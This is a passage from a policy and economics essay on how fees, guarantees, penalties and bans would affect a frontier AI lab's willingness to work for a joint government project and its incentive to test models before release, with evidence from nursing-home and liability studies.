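Excluding equipment can reduce the fee much more than any of these changes. American officials leave out chips and servers bought for the government when they set the target. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other gear at about 80% of the cost of a data centre. If 80% of the project's budget went on equipment, only $20 billion of a $100 billion project would earn a fee. A 5% fee would be $1 billion a year, worth $10 billion. To produce a fee of $175 billion, the project would have to spend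 $17.5 trillion a year, or about a seventh of the world's output. A real budget would also include salaries and electricity, so the excluded share would probably be below 80%, at least in years when the project was not building much.

The table shows the fee's value as a percentage of $1.75 trillion for projects of four sizes. The smallest project matches Anthropic's current spending, and the third is ten times as large, in line with the upper end of MacAskill's proposal for bigger training runs. The last column assumes that equipment makes up 80% of the budget and earns no fee.

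| Project's yearly cost | 5% fee, level | 5% fee, growing 5% a year | 10% fee, growing 5% a year | 5% fee, level, equipment excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $62 billion | 1.8% | 3.5% | 7% | 0.4% |
| $100 billion | 2.9% | 5.7% | 11% | 0.6% |
| $620 billion | 18% | 35% | 71% | 3.5% |
| $1 trillion | 29% | 57% | 114% | 5.7% |

The only combination that replaces the whole valuation is a project that spends $1 trillion in its first year and more every year after, and pays a 10% fee on everything, including chips. Anthropic's computing commitments, which run to 2045, total less than one year of that budget. With the more usual 5% fee and equipment excluded, the same project would replace about 6% of what shareholders own.

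The choice of required return has less effect. If investors want 13% on everything, the level fee rises from $175 billion to about $228 billion. If they accept 5% on the fee because governments are reliable payers, it falls to $87.5 billion, the same as with 5% growth. A $100 billion project paying 5% would then cover just under 6% of the valuation instead of 3%.

### What investors would keep

Under the contract, the lab would keep its cash and perhaps the right to sell its existing models, although the comparison so far has treated everything the shareholders own as lost. These assets count towards K, the part of the participation condition that covers what the lab keeps, so the contract has to replace only the rest of what the shareholders own.

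Anthropic's cash would make the largest certain difference, if it were free to keep. Subtracting the $250 billion from $1.75 trillion would leave $1.5 trillion. The level fee would then fall to $150 billion a year, and the annual cost needed to generate it at a 5% fee rate would fall to $3 trillion.

But Anthropic's computing commitments far exceed the cash it has in the bank. The first version of its prospectus listed contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully found that the company could not cancel 70% of them by value, or $441 billion. A lab that expects its AI sales to keep growing can treat such contracts as a source of future income. If a ban on frontier training made its sales shrink, it would have to pay for computers its customers no longer needed, unless it could pass them on to someone else.

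The joint project might want those computers. If it took over the contracts, Anthropic's shareholders could keep most of the cash. If it built its own data centres and left the contracts with Anthropic, K could be negative, and the company could eventually owe more than it had. The clause that decides who takes the contracts could be worth several times the fee on a $100 billion project to the shareholders.

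Existing products are harder to value. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's sales were running at $80 billion a year at the end of October. If the company could keep half of its revenue as profit without the cost of developing new models, and sales halved every year from $80 billion as customers left for better models, the remaining profits would be worth about $67 billion. Customers who can switch easily might leave faster, although a worldwide ban on outside training would also hold back the models they could switch to.

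A much more generous assumption is that sales stay at $80 billion a year forever. Profits of $40 billion a year would then be worth $400 billion. Shareholders would keep that and the cash, $650 billion in total, leaving $1.1 trillion for the contract to replace. Replacing it would take a level fee of $110 billion a year, which at a 5% fee rate requires $2.2 trillion of fee-bearing cost a year.

If we combine this with the most favourable payment terms, a fee of 10% of cost that grows by 5% a year, the first payment must be $55 billion and the project must spend $550 billion in its first year. That is still about nine times what Anthropic spends now, but it is within the range that MacAskill's training runs might imply, and a determined group of governments could conceivably afford it. These figures assume that the full 10% is paid on chips. If equipment takes up 80% of the budget and earns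 no fee, the required spending goes back up to $2.75 trillion a year.

### If the share price is wrong

Some analysts think that Anthropic's shareholders would give up much less than $1.75 trillion. New Constructs, an independent research firm whose October report Dina describes, calculated that Anthropic would need after-tax operating profit of $358 billion in 2035, on revenue of $3.6 trillion, to justify a $2 trillion valuation. Anthropic is worth $1.1 trillion in the firm's middle scenario and $144 billion in its lowest, which assumes that revenue growth slows to 20% a year from 2028.

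At a valuation of $1.1 trillion, the level fee would still be $110 billion a year. At the lowest estimate, $144 billion, it would be $14.4 billion, which a 5% fee on $288 billion of cost could supply. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments when New Constructs published its report, so the lowest estimate implies that the business itself was worth little more than $10 billion. If shareholders kept the cash, a fee of just over $1 billion a year would replace the value of the business. If the valuation is low enough, then, contracts can compensate investors without any unusual terms.

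Shareholders, however, do not have to accept the sceptics' figure. Someone who agreed with the lowest estimate, from New Constructs, could sell today for about twelve times that value and would have no reason to wait for a government contract. Governments might be right that the price is too high and still fail to persuade investors, who would compare the offer with what other buyers will pay. The owners would get less than the market price if they all tried to sell at once, but any one of them can sell at close to it.

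In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Phalippou (2026) doubts that anyone can calculate the company's true value. He argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years. Recent trading supports his view. Anthropic's fully diluted value rose by more than $800 billion in under two weeks, from the low of $73.85 to the price on December 4. That increase is over sixteen times the value of a 5% fee on a $100 billion project. A fee that met the participation condition when the parties agreed on it could easily fail to meet it by the time the member governments ratified the contract.

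The share price also already includes some allowance for state intervention. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus about its legal fight with the Department of War, as Nolan notes in her report on the first filing, and buyers can read the public proposals to control frontier training. Nobody can infer from the share price how likely buyers think intervention is. But if they see a 10% chance that governments will take the business without paying for it, a price of $1.75 trillion implies that the company would be worth about $1.94 trillion if it were certain to be left alone.

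Which figure to use depends on whether the contract is voluntary. If it is, the market price is the better measure of the lab's outside option, because a lab that refuses still runs the risk of later intervention. If the state forces the contract on the lab, shareholders lose the higher amount, because the price had already fallen in anticipation. The allowance for intervention doesn't shrink the existing gap in either case. It would do so only if the governments' offer made investors think intervention had become more likely, and the price fell further.

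The fall would have to be very large. If the $100 billion project with its level 5% fee took over Anthropic's computing contracts, the shareholders would keep $250 billion in cash but no commercial business. The fee would add $50 billion, so investors would prefer the contract only if the company were worth less than $300 billion without it, or about $17 a share. The shares now trade at around $120.

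## When a modest fee could still attract a lab

A fee of a few percent of cost cannot replace a valuation of $1.75 trillion, but it does not always have to in order to meet the participation condition, C + K ≥ O. The fee only has to cover a small difference if the lab keeps nearly all of its business, or if refusing the contract would leave it with very little. The people who control a lab might also sign a contract that fails the condition, because they care about something other than money.

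### Government work alongside a commercial business

AI companies already do government work for very little. In mid-2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for the military, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's sales were then running at $10 billion a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025), so even the full amount would have been 2% of its annual revenue.

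The ceiling was also only the maximum the department could pay. HigherGov's contract database entry *HQ08832590012* shows that by March 2026 the government had committed about $2 million to OpenAI's agreement, or 1% of the ceiling, although it had extended the work to June 2027. Public records may omit classified work, so the true figure could be higher.

The companies got more than money from these agreements. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on documents The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the labs could receive military test data, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. A supplier that knows what a customer plans to buy can build it first. OpenAI and xAI used their awards to launch government sales units, and they and Google later signed follow-up agreements for classified networks.

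In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for a dollar. According to the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which buys for the rest of the government, Anthropic's offer gave every agency in all three branches up to a year of Claude, with technical help. A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the previous government price for ChatGPT Enterprise was $191 per user a year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000.

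The $1 price was introductory. GSA explains that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchasing process, and that charging for use was the logical next step. By late November 2026, according to GSA's *Buy SI*, OpenAI was charging agencies 50% of its normal usage price and Anthropic was charging 60% of its own. Google and xAI still charged less than a dollar per agency, but only until early 2027.

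Labs will evidently do government work for almost no fee if it helps them sell more later and they can keep selling to everyone else. A joint project that banned the lab from frontier work for other customers would remove most of those later sales. The dollar offers and the military agreements are therefore weak evidence of the fee that an exclusive contract would need.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department suggests that a lab with a growing commercial business can do without a government contract. The company would not sign its follow-up agreement without contractual bans on using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and by September had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).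 Anthropic's revenue still kept growing fast.

Knowledge gained under an exclusive contract could be valuable if the contract ended and the lab returned to the market. Suppose the work delays Anthropic's commercial growth by five years, and the company then resumes where it left off. At a required return of 10%, the same profits arriving five years late are worth $1.09 trillion today instead of $1.75 trillion, a loss of about $660 billion. To recover that loss through later business alone, the lab would have to return about 60% more valuable than it would otherwise have been at the same stage.

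A lab could conceivably come back from a five-year ban valuable enough to make up for the delay, because no other company in the member countries would have been building frontier models. But the joint project would own the models, and its members could license them to the lab's rivals. A one-year delay is much easier to recover from, because it costs about $160 billion and the lab would need to come back only 10% more valuable. Investors could count on this only if governments committed to lifting the ban on a set date.

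### Governments carrying the capital and the risk

A lab's owners might accept a low fee if governments paid for all the computing and bore the losses when a training run failed. The companies that run American nuclear laboratories accept fees of 1% or 2% of cost on roughly these terms. Governments could also take over the computing contracts a frontier lab has already signed, which total about $895 billion for Anthropic.

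This relief is worth much less than $895 billion to shareholders, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If the company could not pay its computing bills, its shares would become worthless and its suppliers would bear the rest of the loss. The relief can therefore save shareholders, at most, the assets that those bills would otherwise consume. If a ban on private training left Anthropic with $250 billion in cash and about $67 billion of future profit from ageing products, protecting all of that would save shareholders about $317 billion, or 18% of the company's valuation.

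Investors also took on the risk for a chance at very large profits, and the contract would remove both. Suppose a lab has an even chance of being worth $400 billion or nothing, so its shares are worth about $200 billion today. A risk-free contract with a fee worth $10 billion would be safer than holding the shares, but investors who want safety can already sell them for about twenty times as much.

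The offer would appeal more to a company running out of money. OpenAI is making large losses and struggling to raise money, and a cost-reimbursement contract covering all its work would end its need for new investors. But its owners do better with private money as long as someone will invest at close to the valuation it is seeking.

Government help may also reduce the value of the business a lab keeps. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former member of a frontier lab's technical staff, imagines the American government guaranteeing a troubled lab's computing commitments in return for board seats, regular reporting and more classified work. Security clearances then divide the staff, development slows, and business customers leave when their contracts are up for renewal. The scenario is invented, but governments do usually attach conditions to a rescue, and customers who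 pay for the best model would notice a delay of a few months.

### A ban, a compulsory order or a market collapse

If member countries banned frontier training outside the joint project, a lab's business would shrink whether it signed the contract or refused. The fee would then need to cover only the difference between those two outcomes, which is mostly what the lab's staff could have earned on permitted work, such as building applications on older models.

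The invented lab would be worth $100 billion if it refused the contract and could keep $40 billion of business if it accepted. A ban would cut the value of refusing by 90%, to $10 billion. The minimum fee would then depend on how much of that $10 billion the lab could keep while working for the project.

| Situation | Outside option | Business kept under contract | Value the contract must add | Level yearly fee at a 10% required return | Yearly cost needed at a 5% fee rate |
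|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | $100 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion | $6 billion | $120 billion |
| Ban, most remaining business kept | $10 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | $200 million | $4 billion |
| Ban, no business kept | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion |

With the ban, an ordinary contractor's fee is enough to attract a lab. Competition among several labs could push the fee even lower, since all but one will be left with the ban and no fee. But the shareholders have lost $90 billion before the negotiation begins, and a fee of $200 million a year pays them only for signing the contract, not for that loss. Whether governments would owe them anything for the ban is a separate legal question.

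Similarly, Anthropic's shareholders would prefer the $300 billion package of cash and fees from a $100 billion project only if refusing it cut the company's value by more than 83%. A 90% fall would leave Anthropic worth $175 billion, which is less than its cash. That could happen only if investors expected the computing bills to use up part of that cash.

None of this lowers the fee unless the lab's investors believe that the ban is coming. American policy has been moving towards closer supervision, but a ban would go much further. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes an executive order of June 2026 that rejected licensing for frontier models and instead let labs voluntarily submit them for government testing before release. It predicts that Washington will first demand more information, then a say over some training runs and releases, and will consider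 a takeover only if those measures fail or there is a crisis.

The government has already interrupted a lab's business. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline (Roytburg, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, 2026). Anthropic later warned in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The restriction was temporary, and Anthropic still went public in November at well above its May valuation, so investors do not seem to expect such orders to last.

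Pressure on a single company can also fail in court. A federal judge overturned the Defense Department's ban on Anthropic in August, according to The Intercept. The department had also designated the company a supply-chain risk under a second law, and Vincent reports that an appeals court had not yet ruled on that case in September. A lab that thinks it can win in court will give a threat less weight when deciding whether to refuse.

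A compulsory order would take the decision away from the lab, so the government could offer a low fee without persuading anyone. According to jhallard, the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026, and jhallard argues that a government that is determined enough will find a legal route. But the order would bind the company, not its researchers, who could resign or slow the work by no longer working late and by putting everything in writing. In jhallard's scenario, a lab forced to alter its model takes twice as long as usual to deliver the new version.

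Governments would not have to threaten anyone if the market for AI companies collapsed. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders say this could happen. They point out that frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. The leading models perform similarly, which holds prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. A company in this position might never recover its costs, even if millions of people find its products useful.

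If investors reach that conclusion, Schneier and Sanders want the United States to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies. Research would follow the national laboratories' model, and public bodies would run the datacentres as they run water or electricity. Investors and executives would get no generous payout. Researchers would earn civil-service pay and could leave if they objected.

The same collapse would make an ordinary contract attractive. In a bankruptcy, lenders and suppliers have to be paid first, so shareholders would get little or nothing. They would prefer a business that earned even 2% of its costs. The lab's computing suppliers would gain more from a rescue than the shareholders would, since governments that kept the lab running would probably pay its bills.

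Since Schneier and Sanders wrote in August, the stock market has valued Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars. Their condition has not been met, though OpenAI is closer to it, with flat sales and difficulty raising money. Even after a steep fall in a lab's value, shareholders might refuse a modest fee, because a share in a nearly bankrupt company is still worth something if the company might recover. A contract that permanently gave up commercial work would remove that chance.

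### Accepting less for the mission

During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Senate hearings in the 1930s had portrayed it as a war profiteer, and it did not want to profit from the bomb. DuPont could accept such a small fee because it kept its chemical and explosives businesses and had never planned to sell plutonium. The government also protected it against claims for damage. Anthropic or OpenAI, by contrast, would be giving up its main business.

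Some owners and staff of AI labs might give up money to make AI development safer. Anthropic's cofounders, for example, have pledged most of their shares to philanthropy. But they hold only about a tenth of the company's shares on a fully diluted basis, so even if they asked for no compensation, about nine tenths of the loss would fall on people who had made no such pledge. The OpenAI Foundation would also have less to spend on its charitable work if its shares lost value.

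People who care about the mission could also reject a contract that paid well. Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department was over how the military could use its models, and a larger fee would not have settled it. A joint project run by several governments, with strict safety rules, might attract such people for a lower fee than any national military programme could, but it might not attract them at any fee if they distrusted one of the member governments.

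### How much profit directors may give up

Directors of an ordinary American company must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely overrule a business decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest, so a board has some freedom to accept low-margin work. It could argue that the contract would bring in later business or prevent a ban. Its legal position would be much weaker if it said openly that it was giving up hundreds of billions of dollars of shareholders' money for the good of the world.

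The duty is stricter when someone offers to buy the whole company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk unfit to control a public forum, they would have breached their duty by refusing a price far above their advisers' valuation.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a public purpose as well as shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity." Its directors could therefore justify a low fee on safety grounds, which would be harder for an ordinary board. They would still have to weigh what shareholders lost, and the law doesn't set how much financial loss a given gain in safety would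 justify.

Nobody has tested these duties on a company close to Anthropic's size. The public benefit corporations that were publicly traded before Anthropic, such as the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, quoted by ABC News, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. A contract that removed most of a company's value would be an extreme version of that test, and shareholders would probably sue.

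Directors who protect a mission can also misjudge it. A paper covered by Fortune (2026) calls this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream company whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. According to the paper, such directors may harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. A board might give up most of its shareholders' money for a joint project that then collapsed or turned out to be less careful than the lab had been.

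At Anthropic, investors as a group could not block the contract, because the board would sign it and the trustees choose most of the directors. Under Delaware law, shareholders must approve a merger or a sale of substantially all the company's assets, but a contract to work for a customer might involve neither. If the project also involved buying the company's existing models, a vote would be more likely, but the founders control just over half of the votes. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. An outside shareholder who disagreed could sell their shares or sue.

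The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so it would have the greatest say in OpenAI's decision. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company, whose directors would need a business reason to accept a low fee. That reason might be that Google could sell computing to the project, or that accepting could keep regulators away from the rest of the group.

### Whether the staff would stay

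A contract that satisfied the board could still fail if the researchers left. At the offer price, Anthropic's employees held options and other equity worth about $47 million each on average. If the shares fell to $17, roughly their value under the $100 billion contract with the computing commitments taken over, the average would drop to about $8 million. Early employees would still be rich, but someone who joined this year could lose most of their pay.

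jhallard expects a lab under government pressure to lose two groups. Senior safety researchers with strong convictions and enough savings leave first, and people who came for the money follow when their shares fall. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so they can move at once. Replacing them with expensive recruits may not work: jhallard points out that Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars and did not catch up.

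A ban on outside training would reduce this danger. Researchers who wanted to build the most capable models could do so only at the contracted lab, unless they moved to a country outside the agreement. Many of them already have more money than they need and, in jhallard's account, care more about interesting problems, prestige and the mission. A market collapse would also help if it hit every lab, because researchers would have fewer rival offers. If only one lab collapsed, its competitors would hire its best people.

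Governments could also pay staff more without paying shareholders more, because they would reimburse salaries as part of the project's cost. A cash bonus of $2 million a year for each of 5,300 employees would cost $10.6 billion, about twice the $5 billion fee on a $100 billion project. American law limits how much of one person's pay a contractor can charge to the government, though agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. A project with its own treaty could set its own limit. Legislators might find such large bonuses hard to defend, but the bonuses would cost far less than compensating every shareholder.

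Staff may have less power to refuse over time. The labs are automating their own research, and jhallard thinks a company run by 15 executives and a largely automated research system would be much easier for a government to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. If governments waited, they might find the staff easier to satisfy, but by then the shareholders might own something even more valuable.

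### Who would accept freely

A prosperous lab would freely accept a modest fee if it could keep training and selling its own frontier models, as the labs did under the 2025 military agreements. It might also accept a short interruption to that business if it expected to return to the market with a lead. A lab that could no longer raise money would have good reason to accept an exclusive contract, and its choice would also be voluntary if governments had not caused its difficulties. In each case, the staff would have to be willing to stay.

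Founders or trustees who accept a low fee for the sake of the mission do so freely, but they are also deciding for investors who may disagree. Investors knew when they bought Anthropic's shares that the company could put its mission ahead of some profit, but few can have expected it to give up nearly all its profit.

MacAskill's design would hire a lab and, at the same time, ban everyone else from frontier training. A low fee could well attract a lab, because any lab that refused would be banned anyway. The winner's consent would be voluntary only in the sense that it could have refused the contract and accepted the ban. Even with the fee, its shareholders would be much poorer than if governments had left the company alone.

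## How the form of payment changes the reward for caution

Suppose a lab has trained a new model and can either release it now or test it for another year. If it releases now, it has a 90% chance of earning $100 billion and a 10% chance of an accident that leaves the lab with nothing and costs the public $1,000 billion. If it tests first, it has a 98% chance of earning $85 billion and a 2% chance of the same accident. Testing reduces the earnings because the money arrives a year later and some customers go elsewhere.

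In a joint project, the member governments would make the final decision on release, but they would rely on the lab to tell them whether the model was ready. A lab that gained from an early release would have a reason to say it was ready.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real odds. Keeping them the same while changing the form of payment shows what effect the payment has. In the model, the lab cares only about its expected earnings, which are the earnings from each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. The model leaves out the lab's costs, so revenue and profit are the same.

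### The same choice under five payments

A lab that keeps everything it earns, as a commercial company does, would release now. Its expected earnings are $90 billion if it releases (90% of $100 billion) and $83.3 billion if it tests (98% of $85 billion).

The public would be much better off if the lab tested first. Expected harm is $100 billion if the lab releases now and $20 billion if it tests first. If we count the lab's earnings as a benefit to society, releasing now has an expected net loss of $10 billion, while testing first has an expected net gain of $63.3 billion. Releasing early therefore earns the lab an extra $6.7 billion but leaves society as a whole $73.3 billion worse off.

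If the governments pay the lab a fixed sum whatever happens, the lab has no financial reason to favor or oppose caution. The governments could order a year of tests without resistance from the lab, but the lab would gain nothing by warning them that the tests were necessary. This assumes that the governments reimburse the cost of testing. Under a fixed-price contract, the lab would pay for the tests itself and could save money by skipping them.

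A yearly fee favours testing. Suppose a lab earns a yearly fee of 5% on a $100 billion project, or $5 billion a year, and the contract ends when the model is released. The lab gets $5 billion if it releases the model now and $10 billion if it tests for a year first.

A year later, the lab would have the same reason to keep testing. Suppose a second year of tests would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1% and reduce the model's earnings by another $15 billion. The expected result for society would fall from $63.3 billion to $59.3 billion, so stopping would be better for society, but the lab would collect another $5 billion if it kept testing. It would also earn the same fee for careless tests as for thorough ones.

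The fee works differently if the contract continues after the release. If it ran for another ten years regardless of what the lab chose, and only an accident could end it, the lab would have fees worth about $31 billion to lose. Testing would save the lab about $2.5 billion on average, so it would have a financial reason to care whether the tests worked.

A guaranteed minimum gives the lab a stronger incentive to release without testing. If the governments promise investors at least $70 billion and let them keep anything above that, releasing is worth $97 billion and testing is worth $84.7 billion. The advantage of releasing grows from $6.7 billion to $12.3 billion. This happens because the guarantee pays out only after an accident, and accidents are five times as likely if the lab doesn't test.

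For a lab that receives a tenth of the revenue, releasing would still be worth more than testing, but only by $0.67 billion ($9 billion against $8.33 billion). Other motives can outweigh a difference that small. If the lab's managers would give up $1 billion to avoid the extra risk of a disaster, they would test under the tenth share but release under full ownership.

### How large a penalty would change the choice

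The governments could also make the lab pay a forfeit, a set sum that it loses if there is an accident. Testing lowers the chance of an accident by 8 percentage points, so each extra dollar of forfeit makes testing 8 cents more attractive. The forfeit that leaves the lab indifferent is therefore

forfeit = expected gain from releasing early ÷ 0.08

Under full ownership, a forfeit of more than about $84 billion would persuade the lab to test. If the lab received a tenth of revenue, the threshold would be about $8.4 billion. With a guaranteed minimum, it would be $154 billion, because the first $70 billion of the forfeit would only cancel the guarantee.

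| Payment | Release now ($ billion) | Test for a year ($ billion) | Lab's preference | Forfeit needed to change it ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | 90 | 83.3 | Release | 84 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 70, with the upside kept | 97 | 84.7 | Release, more strongly | 154 |
| A tenth of revenue | 9 | 8.33 | Release, weakly | 8.4 |
| Fixed sum | Same | Same | None | Any amount |
| Yearly fee of 5, ending at release | 5 | 10 | Test | None |

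All these forfeits are far smaller than the $1,000 billion of harm, because they only have to outweigh what the lab gains by hurrying. But to set one correctly, the governments would need to know how far testing reduces the risk, which the lab probably knows better than they do. A forfeit equal to the full harm would avoid this problem, since the lab would then weigh the public's losses as its own, but no lab could pay it.

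Collecting even $84 billion could be difficult because, in the model, an accident leaves the lab with nothing. The forfeit would have to come from money set aside beforehand, an insurer or a parent company. Without one of these sources, even a court order to pay the full $1,000 billion would not change the lab's choice.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident as though it would cost only $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million of assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

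In Shavell's model, someone who spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x). The best amount of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × harm

A person who cares only about expected losses, and whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause, instead minimises x + p(x) × assets. If their assets equal a tenth of the harm, they choose the level of care that would suit an accident a tenth as bad.

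Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where people pay only if they failed to take proper care. Such a rule would also help in the release-or-test model. If the lab owed the forfeit only when it had skipped the year of tests, testing would remove the risk of paying, and the forfeit needed under full ownership would fall from $84 billion to $67 billion. The contract would have to define an adequate test in advance, which may be hard for a new kind of model.

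Anthropic's roughly $250 billion in cash would cover either sum if it were still there after an accident, though the company's computing suppliers would also have claims on it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, in a discussion of frontier AI, that for companies with this much money, limited assets matter only in large catastrophes. But preventing such catastrophes is a main reason for wanting a joint project.

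Compulsory insurance could spread the cost over time and make the lab pay for its risks before an accident. Governments would have to require it, because a company has little reason to insure against losses it could never pay. Insurance encourages care if the insurer can see what precautions the company takes and charges accordingly. Shavell shows that insurance can make the company less careful if the insurer can't see those precautions. A guaranteed minimum for investors resembles insurance that is free whatever precautions the lab takes.

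Another remedy is to let only companies with enough assets do the dangerous work. Shavell (2005) finds that this discourages excessive risk-taking but can also shut out companies whose work would have been worth the danger. For a joint project, such a requirement would favour Alphabet over a lab short of money, even if that lab were more careful.

### Evidence from polluters and oil drillers

Companies seem to take less care when they can avoid paying for damage. Akey and Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions at the affected subsidiaries rose by 5–9% compared with others. The companies appear to have spent less on pollution controls, and there is little sign that higher production caused the increase.

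*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examined the opposite change, a Texas requirement from 2001 that oil and gas drillers insure against damage beyond what their own assets could cover. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers then broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers' behaviour did not change. Many small companies cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Large drillers already had enough assets to lose, but a frontier lab's assets may not be enough, because it could cause much more damage than an oil well.

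### What the model leaves out

Reputation could make a commercial lab more careful than the release-or-test model predicts. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is a theoretical study of businesses that build on an AI model. These businesses bear some of the costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. A lab on a fixed fee would lose this reward. However, the study does not include catastrophic risks, and most of the $1,000 billion loss in the release-or-test model would fall on people who are not the lab's customers.

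Competition, however, discourages caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's flotation, in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief science officer said it no longer made sense to promise this alone while competitors raced ahead.

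MacAskill's ban on outside training would remove most of this pressure. If the lab lost no customers during the year of tests, it would lose only by waiting for its money. At a required return of 10%, $100 billion received a year later is worth $90.9 billion today, so testing would be worth $89.1 billion and releasing would be worth $90 billion. If six months of tests reduced the risk just as much, testing would be worth $93.4 billion, and even a lab that kept all its earnings would choose to test. A ban could therefore encourage caution as much as changing the form of payment.

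A lab that pauses must still pay for the computers it has contracted to use, which is another cost not included in the model. If a joint project took over those contracts, a pause would cost the lab less under any of the five payments.

The model also treats the lab as a single decision-maker, though its researchers may refuse to release an AI model they think is dangerous. However, many of them own shares and would profit from an early release. Replacing those shares with a salary would remove this incentive, but the researchers would also lose less money if an accident destroyed the company.

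Finally, the model assumes that everyone can see whether the lab has tested. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers reward only the safety measures they can observe, such as Anthropic's public refusal to allow certain military uses. The independent group SaferAI twice lowered its rating of Anthropic's risk management, and investors kept raising their valuation of the company. Revenue was growing very fast, so this doesn't prove that investors ignored the rating. But governments would have the same difficulty observing safety work as customers do. If they paid a bonus for passing certain tests, the lab could concentrate on those tests and neglect research that nobody knew how to grade.

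### Deaths in nursing homes

Critics of commercial AI development often assume that a stronger profit motive makes a company less safe. One way to examine this is to look at private equity firms, which buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit a few years later. Their managers therefore have strong reasons to raise returns quickly.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes in the United States between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The researchers followed 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. They compared the change in death rates at the acquired homes with the change at other homes over the same years.

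In the simpler version of this comparison, deaths during the stay or the following 90 days rose by about 2% of the average rate. But the homes had begun admitting healthier patients after the buyouts, which could hide a decline in care. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used how much closer each patient lived to a private equity home than to another home. This difference affects which home patients enter, because people tend to choose one nearby, but it has little to do with how ill they are. With this method, they estimated that going to a private equity home raised the death rate by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average, which implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

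The homes cut the hours of nursing assistants and other front-line staff by about 3% per patient, but increased the hours of registered nurses, who have more training, by about 10%. This is possibly because regulators watch the number of registered nurses closely. A contracted lab could similarly protect the safety work that governments inspect while cutting other safety work.

Nursing homes resemble government contractors in other ways. They receive about three quarters of their revenue from public programmes and typically report profit margins of only 1% or 2%. The buyouts did not change the homes' reported profit, but their rent payments rose by about 77%, their interest payments rose by more than 200%, and they paid higher management fees to their owners. An owner can also profit by selling a home's building and leaving the home to pay rent on it. A low margin on a contract does not mean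 the owner has little to gain from cutting costs. Governments would need to check what a lab paid to companies connected with its shareholders, including payments for computing.

Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* describes a more recent study that points in the same direction. Researchers compared 49 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 293 similar ones. Emergency department deaths rose by seven per 10,000 visits, or 13%, and the hospitals cut emergency department salaries by 18%. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that deaths in intensive care did not change significantly.

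### Injuries at work

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that workers at companies in other industries became safer after private equity buyouts. Their main sample covers 395 workplaces of 114 publicly traded American companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry and compared injury rates in the four years before and after the buyout.

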